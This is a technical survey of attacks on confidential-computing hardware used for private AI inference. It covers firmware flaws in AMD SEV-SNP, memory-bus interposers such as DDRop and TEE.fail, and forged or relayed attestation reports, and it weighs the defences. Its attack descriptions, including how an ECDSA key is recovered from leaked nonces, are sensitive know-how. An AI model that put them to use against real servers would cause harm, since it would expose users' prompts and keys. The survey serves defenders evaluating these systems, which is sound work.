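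The researchers tested the attack on only one processor model, the EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no machine of either kind whose BIOS they could change. A thousand successes on one chip show that the attack is reliable there, which matters to an attacker who wants to avoid suspicious crashes, but provide little evidence about other models.

For an AI service, the forged measurement may be more useful to an attacker than the ability to read memory. Suppose the operator starts a copy of the inference program with one added line that saves every prompt, and gives it the fingerprint of the approved version. The hospital's software checks the report, finds the right fingerprint and encrypts its notes for the logging program. The attacker can then collect prompts for as long as the program runs, without searching the machine's memory for text.

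These attacks leave traces. The attacker has to corrupt the table before the victim's CVM starts, so an intruder who arrives later must first restart SEV-SNP. For Fabricked or Mior, the intruder must also replace the BIOS and reboot. A well-run operator's monitoring should detect an unplanned reboot and a changed BIOS. This helps against an intruder or a rogue employee, but not against an operator who attacks its own customers.

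### Reading what the cache still holds

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, requires control of only the hypervisor. It reads secrets that the processor has failed to clear from its cache, without altering the table.

A processor's first-level cache can keep a given piece of data in any of several slots. Checking every slot takes time, so AMD's processors predict the right one from a short hash of the address and check the full address afterwards. If two addresses share a hash, the processor can start work with data from the wrong slot. It discards the result, but the timing of its instructions can still reveal what the data was. AMD disclosed flaws of this type in July 2025 as Transient Scheduler Attacks. At the time, researchers knew how to exploit only hashes of virtual addresses, which ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor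 also hashes physical and internal addresses, which exposes protected data to these attacks.

The hypervisor gets the data into the cache by deliberately starting a CVM in a way that will fail. The processor loads part of the CVM's saved state before the start fails, then skips the usual clean-up. The team used this to recover a CVM's saved register values and, separately, a disk-encryption key. For the key, it modified the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to use SEV-Step, a known technique for advancing a CVM in tiny steps, to stop it at the right moment. The Hacker News reports that the team believes this would work, but the published demonstration of key theft relied on the modified kernel.

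Registers hold very little data at a time, so Skyfall is much better suited to stealing keys than to copying a long prompt. An attacker who gets the key that protects a user's session with the service can decrypt the whole session from recorded network traffic. The technique also exposed decrypted microcode updates, which AMD normally keeps secret, and memory belonging to the processor's most privileged operating mode.

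Three other recent attacks affect integrity in different ways:

- StackWarp interferes with the stack pointer, the register that tells a program where its temporary data and return addresses are. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, conclude that SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees fail when simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core, is switched on.
- *BreakFAST* (2026) tricks the PSP into making privileged writes on the attacker's behalf. In May AMD (2026) disclosed two flaws reported by Schlüter, Philipp Giersfeld and Shinde, one of them rated 8.5, which could potentially let an attacker run code inside the PSP.
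- Staleus makes the PSP ignore the processor's cache, so that it copies old data from main memory and a CVM loses its latest changes. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates it only 4.0, partly because the attacker has to get the timing exactly right.

AMD describes code execution in the PSP as a potential result. This would be the worst of these outcomes, since every other SEV-SNP check relies on that processor.

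### Intel TDX

Intel's TDX handles the hypervisor's requests about each CVM with an Intel-signed software module, which runs on the main processor in a mode the hypervisor cannot enter. TDX has no counterpart to the PSP, so Staleus does not apply to it.

TDX has nevertheless had a comparably serious failure. In February 2026, Google and Intel published a joint security review of TDX 1.5 that found five vulnerabilities. The most serious, CVE-2025-30513, concerned live migration, in which an operator moves a running CVM from one server to another. During the move, a malicious host could change the CVM's attributes to make it debuggable and then read its decrypted contents. Intel has fixed the flaw. The result is similar to what the ETH Zurich group achieved on AMD. Both designs include a legitimate way for the host to read a CVM, and the protection depends on a setting that the host must not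 be able to change.

*Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 further vulnerabilities in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some did not yet have a fix. A critical rating does not by itself mean that a hypervisor can read a CVM.

The longer list of attacks on AMD is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer, because researchers find more flaws in designs they can inspect. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study how both companies check the internal network's configuration. They gave up on Intel because its mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, and continued with AMD, which publishes documentation and a reference implementation. An intelligence service with the resources of RAND's top category could put far more work into Intel's undocumented parts than a university group can.

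### How a client learns that a server is unpatched

An attestation report contains version numbers as well as the measurement. On AMD processors, these cover the PSP's bootloader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. AMD's security bulletins list the lowest version number that is safe from each flaw, and a careful client refuses to send anything to a server that reports a lower one.

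To be patched against Fabricked, an EPYC 9005 processor must run SEV-SNP firmware version 5 or later. The minimum is 28 (1C in AMD's hexadecimal notation) on the EPYC 9004 and 29 on the older EPYC 7003, where the client must also check a separate flag. For the flaws in the May bulletin, the client must check a different field, which must be at least 2 on the EPYC 9005. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, which covers StackWarp, sets a minimum microcode version. No single field in the attestation report therefore shows whether a server is patched. Somebody has to combine the bulletins into a list of minimum values for each processor family and keep it current.

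Old firmware cannot simply report a newer version number, because AMD derives the signing key partly from the version numbers. The check is useful even against Mior, which forges the measurement of the CVM's software but not the version numbers. Those come from the PSP, so a client that requires the fixed firmware should still reject a vulnerable server. An attacker running code inside the PSP would be harder to rule out.

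The check has limits that a client program can't remove:

- The report does not vouch for the BIOS. Schlüter and colleagues installed a modified BIOS on their test machine and SEV-SNP started normally.
- It says nothing about the hypervisor, so a client cannot tell whether the operator has fixed the KVM flaw.
- A server can go backwards. In February AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let a privileged attacker downgrade the SEV firmware, along with another weakness in the start-up of the Reverse Map Table. A client that checked last month needs to check again.

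The operator cannot make some repairs itself. Three side-channel flaws in AMD's Turin processors (the EPYC 9005 series) could expose data between programs inside one virtual machine. Customers have to patch the guest operating system themselves and then stop and restart the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). On a private AI service, the customer is usually the model provider. The service's users could tell whether the provider had installed the patch only by checking the measurement, which changes when the provider updates the operating system. They would also need someone to publish the measurement of the patched version.

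### What the GPU adds

NVIDIA's protected mode puts a firewall around most of the GPU's memory. The hardware blocks the host's reads and writes, and data enters or leaves only through the GPU's copy engines, which handle the encryption. The data inside is in plaintext, so only the firewall protects it there.

A confidential GPU is only as safe from the operator as the CPU it works with, because the CVM's memory holds the driver, its keys and the prompt before the driver encrypts it. A hypervisor that can read that memory with Mior doesn't need to attack the GPU. With a forged measurement, the attacker can also attach a genuine GPU to a malicious CVM, and the GPU's own report will still be correct. (Presenting a report from somebody else's GPU is a different attack, which belongs with the attacks on attestation.)

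Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, did the most detailed independent analysis of the H100's protected mode. They modified the GPU's kernel driver, the only part of the system whose source code is open, to watch how it communicates with the GPU. They reported several weaknesses to NVIDIA, including the unencrypted command metadata already described, which lets a hypervisor learn something about the timing and pattern of the work. They had to rely partly on informed guesses about the closed firmware. Their analysis gives some reassurance about the encrypted path but much less about the firmware, where the small number of published flaws may again be due to researchers' limited access.

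The links between GPUs matter for this attacker mainly when the operator's software controls the switch that joins them. On Blackwell, misrouted traffic should expose only ciphertext. Hopper's links are unencrypted, so their security depends on one CVM having all eight GPUs. Timing can also leak information over such links. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta et al., 2023) showed that a program on one GPU in an older NVIDIA DGX-1 server could time accesses to another GPU's cache and work out which application was running there. That attacker was another tenant on the same machine. Assigning the whole server to one CVM excludes other tenants, but a customer who rents only one or two GPUs does not automatically get that benefit.

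An operator can also turn off the protected mode to avoid the slowdown, and only a client that checks the GPU's report will know.

Rowhammer also works on the memory of some graphics cards. In GPUBreach (2026), researchers at the University of Toronto used it to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. An unprivileged program could then read and write other programs' data on the GPU, and take over the host by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver. The researchers used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, so the demonstration does not carry over directly to the H100 and B200, which use high-bandwidth memory. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's GPU, which is difficult when the GPU serves only one virtual machine. Small providers that divide cheaper cards among several customers have more reason to worry, and should at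 least turn on the memory's error correction, which repairs single flipped bits.

### Patches and the rate of new flaws

A vendor can answer nearly everything above by saying that the flaw has been fixed. On AMD the record looks like this:

| Attack | Attacker controls | Demonstrated effect | AMD's fix | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Read and alter a CVM, forge its report | October 2025 | October 2025 |
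| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Alter a CVM's execution | June–July 2025 (EPYC 9005) | January 2026 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Read and alter a CVM, forge its report | November–December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Undo a CVM's recent changes | November–December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | Read and alter a CVM, forge its report | Firmware August 2026; platform package due December | November 2026 |
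| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Read registers and keys | Microcode August 2026; platform package due November | November 2026 |

This answer is partly convincing. In most of these cases, AMD had a fix ready months before the flaw became public, and the researchers withheld their work until then. Operators also needed fewer updates than the number of attacks suggests. For the EPYC 9005, one firmware release on 26 November 2025 dealt with Fabricked, Staleus and the two flaws in the May bulletin. An operator who installed it promptly was protected against all of them before any became public.

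But AMD releases its firmware to server makers, who build it into their own BIOS updates, which operators then have to install. The dates in the table are when that process starts. Mior was public in mid-November, while the platform package was still due in December. Until a customer's server maker ships the update, the customer can do little except ask for the standalone firmware.

Servers are also vulnerable before a fix exists. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and took three to four months to release the first fixes. Counting BreakFAST, there were seven named attacks in fourteen months, or one every two months. If the other flaws took about as long to fix, AMD would on average have known of one or two unfixed flaws at any given time. This estimate is rough because the flaws came in clusters, and it excludes any that an attacker found and did not report.

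Mior is unrelated to Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked did not stop it. Even a server that installed every update on the day of release was therefore still vulnerable to Mior from the end of 2025 until at least August 2026. Throughout that period, a careful customer checking the server's attestation reports would have seen the newest version numbers. A patch also protects only prompts sent after it is installed, not anything an attacker has already copied.

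How much a patch helps depends on who the attacker is. When an intruder has stolen a password, the operator still wants the flaws closed, and each update removes one of the intruder's methods. Exploiting a flaw before the operator patches it would take unusual skill, good timing and, for the worst attacks, control of the BIOS. A CVM protects against this intruder much better than an ordinary server, where the same password exposes every prompt at once.

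A dishonest operator can keep one server on old firmware for as long as clients accept the old version number. The hospital should therefore ask the service which minimum versions its client software enforces, and how soon after an AMD or Intel bulletin it raises them. Raising them immediately would shut out every server that has not been updated, including those whose manufacturer has not yet shipped the fix. This gives a provider a commercial reason to allow a grace period, during which the details of the attack may already be public.

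## Attacks on the memory bus by someone with physical access

An interposer sits between the processor and a memory module, so everything the processor writes to that module or reads from it passes through the interposer as ciphertext. Interposer attacks exploit the way the processor encrypts main memory, and no firmware update can change the encryption circuit. A client therefore cannot protect itself from these attacks by refusing servers with out-of-date firmware. In four experiments made public since autumn 2025, researchers used interposers to steal signing keys, read protected memory and forge attestation reports, in some cases on fully updated servers.

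### What the small enclaves had

SGX first appeared on PC processors, where it protected a small region of memory. The encryption engine kept counters for that region, increased them with every write and mixed them into the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced two different ciphertexts. When the processor read data back, the engine checked it against the current counter, and a replayed old copy failed the check. The assurance that data is current is called freshness.

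The counters took up too much space to keep inside the processor. If they had been left unprotected in main memory, an attacker could have restored an old counter along with the old data. The engine therefore used an integrity tree, in which each level of counters protected the level below it, and the small set at the top never left the chip.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper that first appeared in 2021, explains why the company dropped the tree from its servers. Storing more top-level counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor may then have to fetch one more counter from main memory whenever it uses protected data. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel wanted to expand encrypted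 memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048, which would take four more levels. These fetches already slowed programs that used a lot of SGX memory, so Intel removed the tree and kept only the small delay from encryption.

According to Johnson and colleagues, the server version still protects confidentiality and integrity and prevents replay when the attack comes from software, but it now protects only confidentiality against hardware attacks. A footnote limits even that protection to attackers who see each ciphertext once and cannot watch while the data changes. This covers a thief who removes a memory module and takes it away, but not someone with an interposer, who can watch for weeks.

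The wires that link two processors on the same board are also exposed, and Intel kept the stronger protection for that link. The hardware encrypts protected traffic with a counter and checks it for tampering and replay. This adds much less overhead than it would in memory, because a link needs only a running count at each end rather than a count for every memory location.

AMD made a similar choice for SEV-SNP. Keeping a fresh value for every write does not scale to TEEs with gigabytes of memory, according to *Obelix* (2025), a paper on hiding a program's behaviour from the host. AMD instead relies on the Reverse Map Table to stop the hypervisor from putting old ciphertext back, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology. But the table controls only what software may write, so it does not constrain an interposer on the wires to the memory.

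### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Server processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Before and after encrypting a block, the engine combines it with a tweak, a number that depends on the block's physical address. *CipherGuard* (2025), which proposes a software defence, gives AMD's formula as

*c* = Enc(*m* ⊕ *T*(*a*)) ⊕ *T*(*a*)

where *m* is the plaintext, *c* the ciphertext, *T*(*a*) the tweak for address *a*, and ⊕ a bit-by-bit combination called XOR. The tweak gives the same text different ciphertexts at different addresses, so an attacker cannot find a repeated word by looking for repeated ciphertext across memory. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. This is deterministic encryption: the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, for as long as the key stays the same.

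Suppose a program writes to one address three times, first all zeros, then all ones, then all zeros again. With invented ciphertexts, an observer on the bus would see:

| Write | Plaintext | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes on every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000… | 7a1c… | 7a1c… |
| 2 | ffff… | e350… | e350… |
| 3 | 0000… | 7a1c… | 19b8… |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can tell when a memory address returns to an earlier value, because the ciphertext repeats. If they also know that the program clears its memory before using it, as many programs do, they can infer without the key that any later value matching the first is zero. By watching an address for longer, they can build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value. This works well when the value has only a few possibilities, such as yes or no.

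Cryptographic code is a good target. Programmers write it in "constant time", which means that neither its duration nor the addresses it uses depend on the secret key. One common building block swaps two numbers if a key bit is 1 and writes both back unchanged if the bit is 0, so the program does the same work either way. But *Zebrafix* (2025) explains that a ciphertext changes if and only if the plaintext does, so someone observing the bus can work out the key bit by checking whether the ciphertexts changed.

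Chuang and colleagues used this kind of matching to steal a signing key. To make an ECDSA signature, a program picks a new secret number *k* and multiplies a fixed point on a curve by it. For speed, the program first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching the table entry for each group. The observer records the ciphertexts of the table entries and matches them with the ciphertexts that appear during signing. Each match reveals a few bits of *k*.

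An observer who has all of *k* can compute the private key *d* from one signature. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where *s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k* modulo a public number *n*, and *h* is the hash of the signed message. The observer knows everything in this equation except *d*, and solving it gives *d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* modulo *n*.

The same method is poorly suited to reading prompts directly. Programs commonly store each token as a 4-byte number, so a 16-byte block holds four tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a block can take 10²⁰ values, and the observer would need a separate dictionary for every address. An attacker who wants prompts would do better to steal a key and use it to get the plaintext another way.

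### From a laboratory instrument to second-hand parts

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) described an attack that tapped the memory bus and recorded only the addresses. Unlike the data, the addresses travel unencrypted, and they reveal which parts of its memory a program uses. Earlier work put the price of a bus-tapping setup at around $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory, but the 2025 experiments greatly weakened this argument.

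WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack in which the interposer records the traffic without changing it. It targeted SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use the older DDR4 memory. The team slowed the bus so that second-hand electronics could keep up, and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, as SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum overview of these attacks, puts WireTap's cost at about the same as that of TEE.fail, the same group's next attack, which cost less than $1,000.

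Battering RAM, which became public at about the same time, is an active attack on the same kind of memory. It uses an interposer, a board that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so that software can reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. KU Leuven, where most of the team works, says the board costs less than 50 euros.

Intel had anticipated such duplicate addresses when it removed the integrity tree. Its servers mark protected data with a spare bit in the memory, and trusted firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses overlap. The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses only after the attacker flips a switch, according to a statement by the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). It also bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD made for BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which members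 of the same team created duplicate addresses.

Battering RAM let the attacker read and write any protected memory on SGX. SGX encrypts all enclaves on a server with one key, so ciphertext from a victim's enclave still decrypts correctly when the attacker's own enclave reads it. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so ciphertext moved from one virtual machine to another decrypts to noise. The attacker could still corrupt a victim's memory on SEV-SNP or restore an old copy of it.

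Neither of these attacks worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. TEE.fail, which the WireTap group published on 28 October 2025, works on DDR5. It is again passive, and it targeted fifth-generation Xeon servers and AMD's Zen 5. The equipment could observe only one of the sixteen memory channels that an Intel server needs for TDX, so the attacker also had to control the operating system to place the targeted data on that channel and pause the victim at the right moments. Without that control, someone who fitted the board would have recorded only a sixteenth of the traffic, nearly all of it useless.

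With that control, the team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies and which both SGX and TDX attestation depend on. The machine had Intel's best status, UpToDate, so a client would have seen no missing patches. The forum overview gives the time needed as about 15 minutes and describes a forged TDX report that passed verification at the highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements.

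On AMD, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a CVM. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it only controls what software can read, and the interposer captured the same ciphertext from the memory bus.

### DDRop

Passive attacks cannot change memory, and slowing the bus makes them easier to notice. DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, is an active attack on DDR5 that runs at the memory's full speed. Its parts cost $159, assuming a batch of ten and excluding research and assembly. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data from one.

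The interposer causes the memory module to discard chosen writes without any error reaching the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because the processor itself encrypted it and wrote it to that address. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, in which a reader cannot tell that the latest line is missing.

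On TDX, DDRop targets page tables, the lists that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. TDX keeps them encrypted, and only Intel's trusted module can change them. When the hypervisor asks for a new table, the module fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps its earlier contents, which the attacker has prepared. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address on the server, including other customers' memory and the records that TDX keeps about each CVM. This step worked every time.

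The attacker's next step depends on which of two integrity modes the server uses. In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker can corrupt the record of whether the host may debug a victim's CVM. The record is encrypted with the victim's key, so whatever the attacker writes decrypts to random bits. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 97%. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in plaintext through TDX's debugging functions and restores the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation report looks the same as before.

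The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, attaches a tag that the processor can use to check the data. This stops one virtual machine from tampering with memory under another's key, so the debugging attack fails. An attacker can still alter the record of a CVM they started, because that record uses a key under which the attacker's machine can write valid data. In both modes, the attacker can start a CVM with any software, replace its measurement with a trusted program's, and obtain a correctly signed report, much as Mior allows on AMD.

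An operator who turns on the stronger mode therefore protects CVMs that are already running, but new clients can still be deceived. The mode helps against a technician working with an outside accomplice, because the pair would also have to steer customers to the rogue machine. It helps much less against a dishonest operator, who decides where every request goes.

DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, where the attacker can leave a protected virtual machine running on old data they selected. The full takeover and the forged report were demonstrated on Intel's TDX.

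| Attack | Public | Target | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | SGX on DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses | Any SGX memory read or altered; SEV-SNP memory replayed |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Intel attestation key; signing keys from a CVM on AMD |
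| DDRop | September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | $159 | Drops writes | TDX memory read in the default mode; TDX measurement forged in both modes |

### Copying one machine's memory and stealing its key

An attacker who copies a CVM's memory gets only the prompts that one server is handling at the time. To get more, the attacker has to keep the interposer in place and copy the memory again, and loses access when somebody removes the interposer or retires the server.

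An attacker who steals an attestation key can use it far beyond the machine it came from. With such a key, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for any processor, including one with no TEE. The attacker needs the interposer only once, to extract the key, and can do this at home on a second-hand machine of their own. The rest of the attack needs only software. In one demonstration, a front end for a language model ran without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

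The attacker still needs to get prompts sent to the false server. An operator can send them there, and so can someone who owns machines on a network that accepts anybody's hardware. Someone who steals a key but cannot influence where requests go can run a convincing false server, but it will not receive any prompts.

DDRop's forged measurement falls between the two. The attacker does not extract a key, because the server itself signs the false report. The rogue program must run on a machine with an interposer installed, so deceiving the users of a hundred servers would take a hundred interposers, unless the operator routed all those users to one such machine.

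Intel gives every server its own certification key, which offers a partial defence because false servers using a stolen key all present the identity of the machine the key came from. A client that accepts any genuine Intel processor will accept them, but a client that checks a list of the cloud company's own machines will reject a key from somebody's home server. Intel says platform owners can support such checks by identifying which certificates belong to them. This check fails if the attacker stole the key from a machine on the list.

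Updates help only temporarily. Intel ties the key to the machine's patch level, so a client that requires a newer level should stop accepting the old key. But an attacker who still has the interposer and the machine can extract the new key in the same way.

### The dispute over scope

AMD and Intel both responded that their products don't promise protection against attacks of this kind. Intel's reply to the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms and leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Intel can fairly say that it gave notice, since its engineers described the missing protections four years before anyone exploited their absence. It also knew that something like DDRop was possible. In October 2025 it thanked two researchers at the security company Fortanix for describing an attack that would need an interposer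 able to replay memory. Intel placed that attack out of scope too, eleven months before such an interposer existed.

A vendor can still fix a flaw that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that needs physical access and that AMD also considers out of scope, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. That flaw was in firmware, whereas Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot issue a microcode update for the memory encryption engine. The vendors' refusal to fix interposer attacks on existing chips therefore probably reflects the limits of what they can change at least as much as the scope of their threat models.

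Researchers reply that customers buy TEEs to keep out the excluded attackers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, administrators and contractors with access to the racks; suppliers who could plant an interposer or a modified module in transit; and operators whom a government compels to open a machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE's purpose as keeping the cloud provider from seeing the computation, and the provider has physical access by definition.

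The researchers have the stronger argument when a service tells users that its operator cannot read their prompts. Intel and AMD's position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company as an organisation and wants protection from stolen passwords and curious administrators. DDRop poses little risk to that customer as long as the company guards its buildings.

### What remains undemonstrated

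There are still no public reports of an interposer attack on a real customer or of a prompt being extracted from a hyperscale data centre. The researchers worked on machines they controlled. The TEE.fail team attacked a non-production instance of BuilderNet, a service in the Ethereum cryptocurrency system that relies on TDX.

Memory-bus attacks are harder to carry out in a data centre than in a laboratory, partly for practical reasons. Installing the DDRop board takes minutes, but the server has to be shut down first, and a monitoring system should record the interruption. In a large data centre, the attacker would also have to find the right machine among many thousands, although an attacker who only wants a valid key can use any server whose keys the clients accept.

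None of these obstacles stops the operator, which can schedule the maintenance and switch off the alarm. The experiments come close to fully demonstrating an attack by the operator. DDRop read a CVM's private memory on a current Intel platform, and the same attack could copy a prompt if it were in that memory at the time. An interposer can't be fitted to the GPU memory on the H100 and B200, because that memory has no socket.

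### What new memory encryption would have to do

The four attacks exploit different gaps, so a partial fix would not stop them all. Ciphertext that changes on every write would defeat the ciphertext matching in WireTap and TEE.fail. It would not by itself stop DDRop, because the processor still could not detect that a newer version should exist. An integrity tag detects altered data, which is why Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against Battering RAM, but an old block with its old tag still passes the check. To detect a dropped write, the processor needs a record of the latest version where the attacker cannot reach it, which means returning to a tree of counters with its root inside the chip.

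By a rough estimate, that would require counters taking up about a seventh as much memory as the data. Intel's factor of eight per level fits a design in which one 64-byte line of counters covers eight lines of data. In such a design, the lowest level takes up an eighth as much memory as the data, the next a sixty-fourth, and so on. A server with 1 TB of protected data would need roughly 146 GB for counters, plus any space for tags. The slowdown depends on how often the processor finds the counters it needs in its cache.

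AI inference might tolerate that slowdown better than many other workloads, because most of its heavy work uses GPU memory. An inference server could also apply the strongest protection only to a small region that holds its keys, its page tables and the records about each CVM, which the published attacks compromised. Prompts outside that region would still have ordinary encryption. Neither idea would help a server already in use, since both need a new memory encryption engine.

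Until then, programmers can partly compensate in software. Zebrafix places a changing counter next to sensitive data so that each 16-byte block differs at every write, and CipherGuard uses a compiler to make similar changes automatically. These tools protect keys from a passive observer but do nothing against dropped writes. They also cannot protect code that the model provider does not control, such as the Intel enclave from which Chuang and colleagues took the certification key.

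Neither Intel nor AMD mentions new encryption hardware in its replies to these attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they guard, notes that Intel discontinued the PC version of SGX partly for performance reasons, even though its encryption resisted this kind of attack. The paper considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

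## How proof of a genuine machine can be borrowed or redirected

Mior, TEE.fail and DDRop let an attacker produce false attestation reports. In other attacks, the client verifies a true report from an uncompromised machine, then sends its prompt to a different machine. These attacks work because attestation has several steps, and each proves less than the client may assume.

### One attestation, step by step

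Suppose the hospital's client program wants to send a doctor's note to a server with Intel TDX.

1. The client picks a random number, the challenge, and the server has to include it in the signed report. This proves that the report is new, so an attacker cannot replay one from before a break-in. It does not prove which machine answered, because a server in the middle can pass the challenge on to another.
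2. The hypervisor creates the CVM, and Intel's TDX module hashes the contents to produce the measurement. This identifies the program that the CVM started with, but not the files that the program reads from disk later.
3. The CPU writes a local report with the hashes of the CVM and the TDX module, plus a data field that the CVM's own software fills in. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe how the hypervisor carries this report to Intel's quoting enclave, which checks a tag from the CPU and then signs. The hypervisor can withhold the report but not edit it. The signature does not prove that the signing key is still only inside the machine, or that the contents of the data field are true. AMD's firmware likewise copies that field into its reports without interpreting it, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation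 Considered Harmful*.
4. A chain of certificates links the signing key to Intel. It proves that Intel certified the key for a genuine processor at a certain patch level, but gives no owner or address.
5. The client compares the measurement, version numbers and challenge with the values it expects. A match proves that the server started the expected program, not that the program is harmless. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, note that the evidence is only as useful as the client's ability to interpret it.
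6. The client encrypts the note to a key named in the data field, or the model provider releases the key to its weights. This is safe only if the attested CVM holds the matching private key and nobody else does.

Mistakes in the fifth step can make all the others ineffective. Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in CVMs, disclosed in August 2026 that its client could accept AMD reports with an empty or missing data field. Such a report contains neither the challenge nor the server's key, so it could be old or come from another machine. The flaw's severity score was 9.1 out of 10.

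### A GPU report from another computer

The GPU produces a separate report, signed with its own NVIDIA key. The report proves that a genuine GPU in protected mode answered the challenge, but not that this GPU is attached to the CVM the client is talking to. Normally the attested software in the CVM establishes that link by checking the GPU and agreeing on encryption keys with it.

Chuang and colleagues broke this connection in the TEE.fail experiments. They had already used a stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's report, so they controlled the software that was supposed to check the GPU. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They targeted dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged applications under TDX. The unprotected language-model front end that passed NVIDIA's check relied on dstack, and a tool for hosting programming notebooks passed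 the same way.

An attacker only needs access to one genuine GPU in protected mode for long enough to answer the challenge, so the team did not have to break the GPU or steal its key. Using a new random number for each client doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward the number to that GPU.

Chantasantitam and colleagues built a research system on TDX and the H100 that puts the GPU's attestation token inside the data the CPU signs, so an attacker cannot swap in another GPU's token after the CPU has signed. But the design assumes that the CPU's signing key is safe, and its threat model excludes physically swapped GPUs.

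In a stronger design, the GPU would sign an identifier for the CVM it serves. This would expose a borrowed report as long as the CPU's report was genuine. But someone who can forge the CPU's report could copy the GPU's signed identifier into it. Chuang and colleagues therefore describe remedies that concern the CPU, such as checking where it is or accepting only certain chips, and do not describe any change to NVIDIA's report.

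### Diversion to another server

In an ordinary TLS connection, the server presents a certificate that lets the browser verify the server's hostname, but not the software running there. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed standard called TLS-a. Both send an attestation report in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but no longer checks which server it is. Someone who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

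This is harmless if every such server is sound, but if one has an interposer on its memory bus, the attacker can send the hospital's connection there and every check will pass. Suppose 1,000 servers run the same program and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised. A client that insists on one particular server faces a 0.1% risk, but an attacker who can divert the client to any of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised server.

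The main defence is to require the service's ordinary certificate as well as the report. The attacker then also needs a certificate for the service's hostname, and the user again relies on the certificate authorities that issue them. This works well against an outsider on the network but does little against the operator, which often holds the certificate already and decides where each request goes.

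### Relaying a genuine report

In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and an uncompromised server and presents the server's attestation report as its own. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced RA-TLS, warned of this attack and proposed including information about the server's TLS key in the attestation. Many later designs do something similar.

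In a typical design, the CVM creates a temporary key pair and puts a hash of the public key and the client's challenge into the report. It then signs part of the handshake with the private key. The client takes this signature as proof that the attested CVM is at the other end of the connection.

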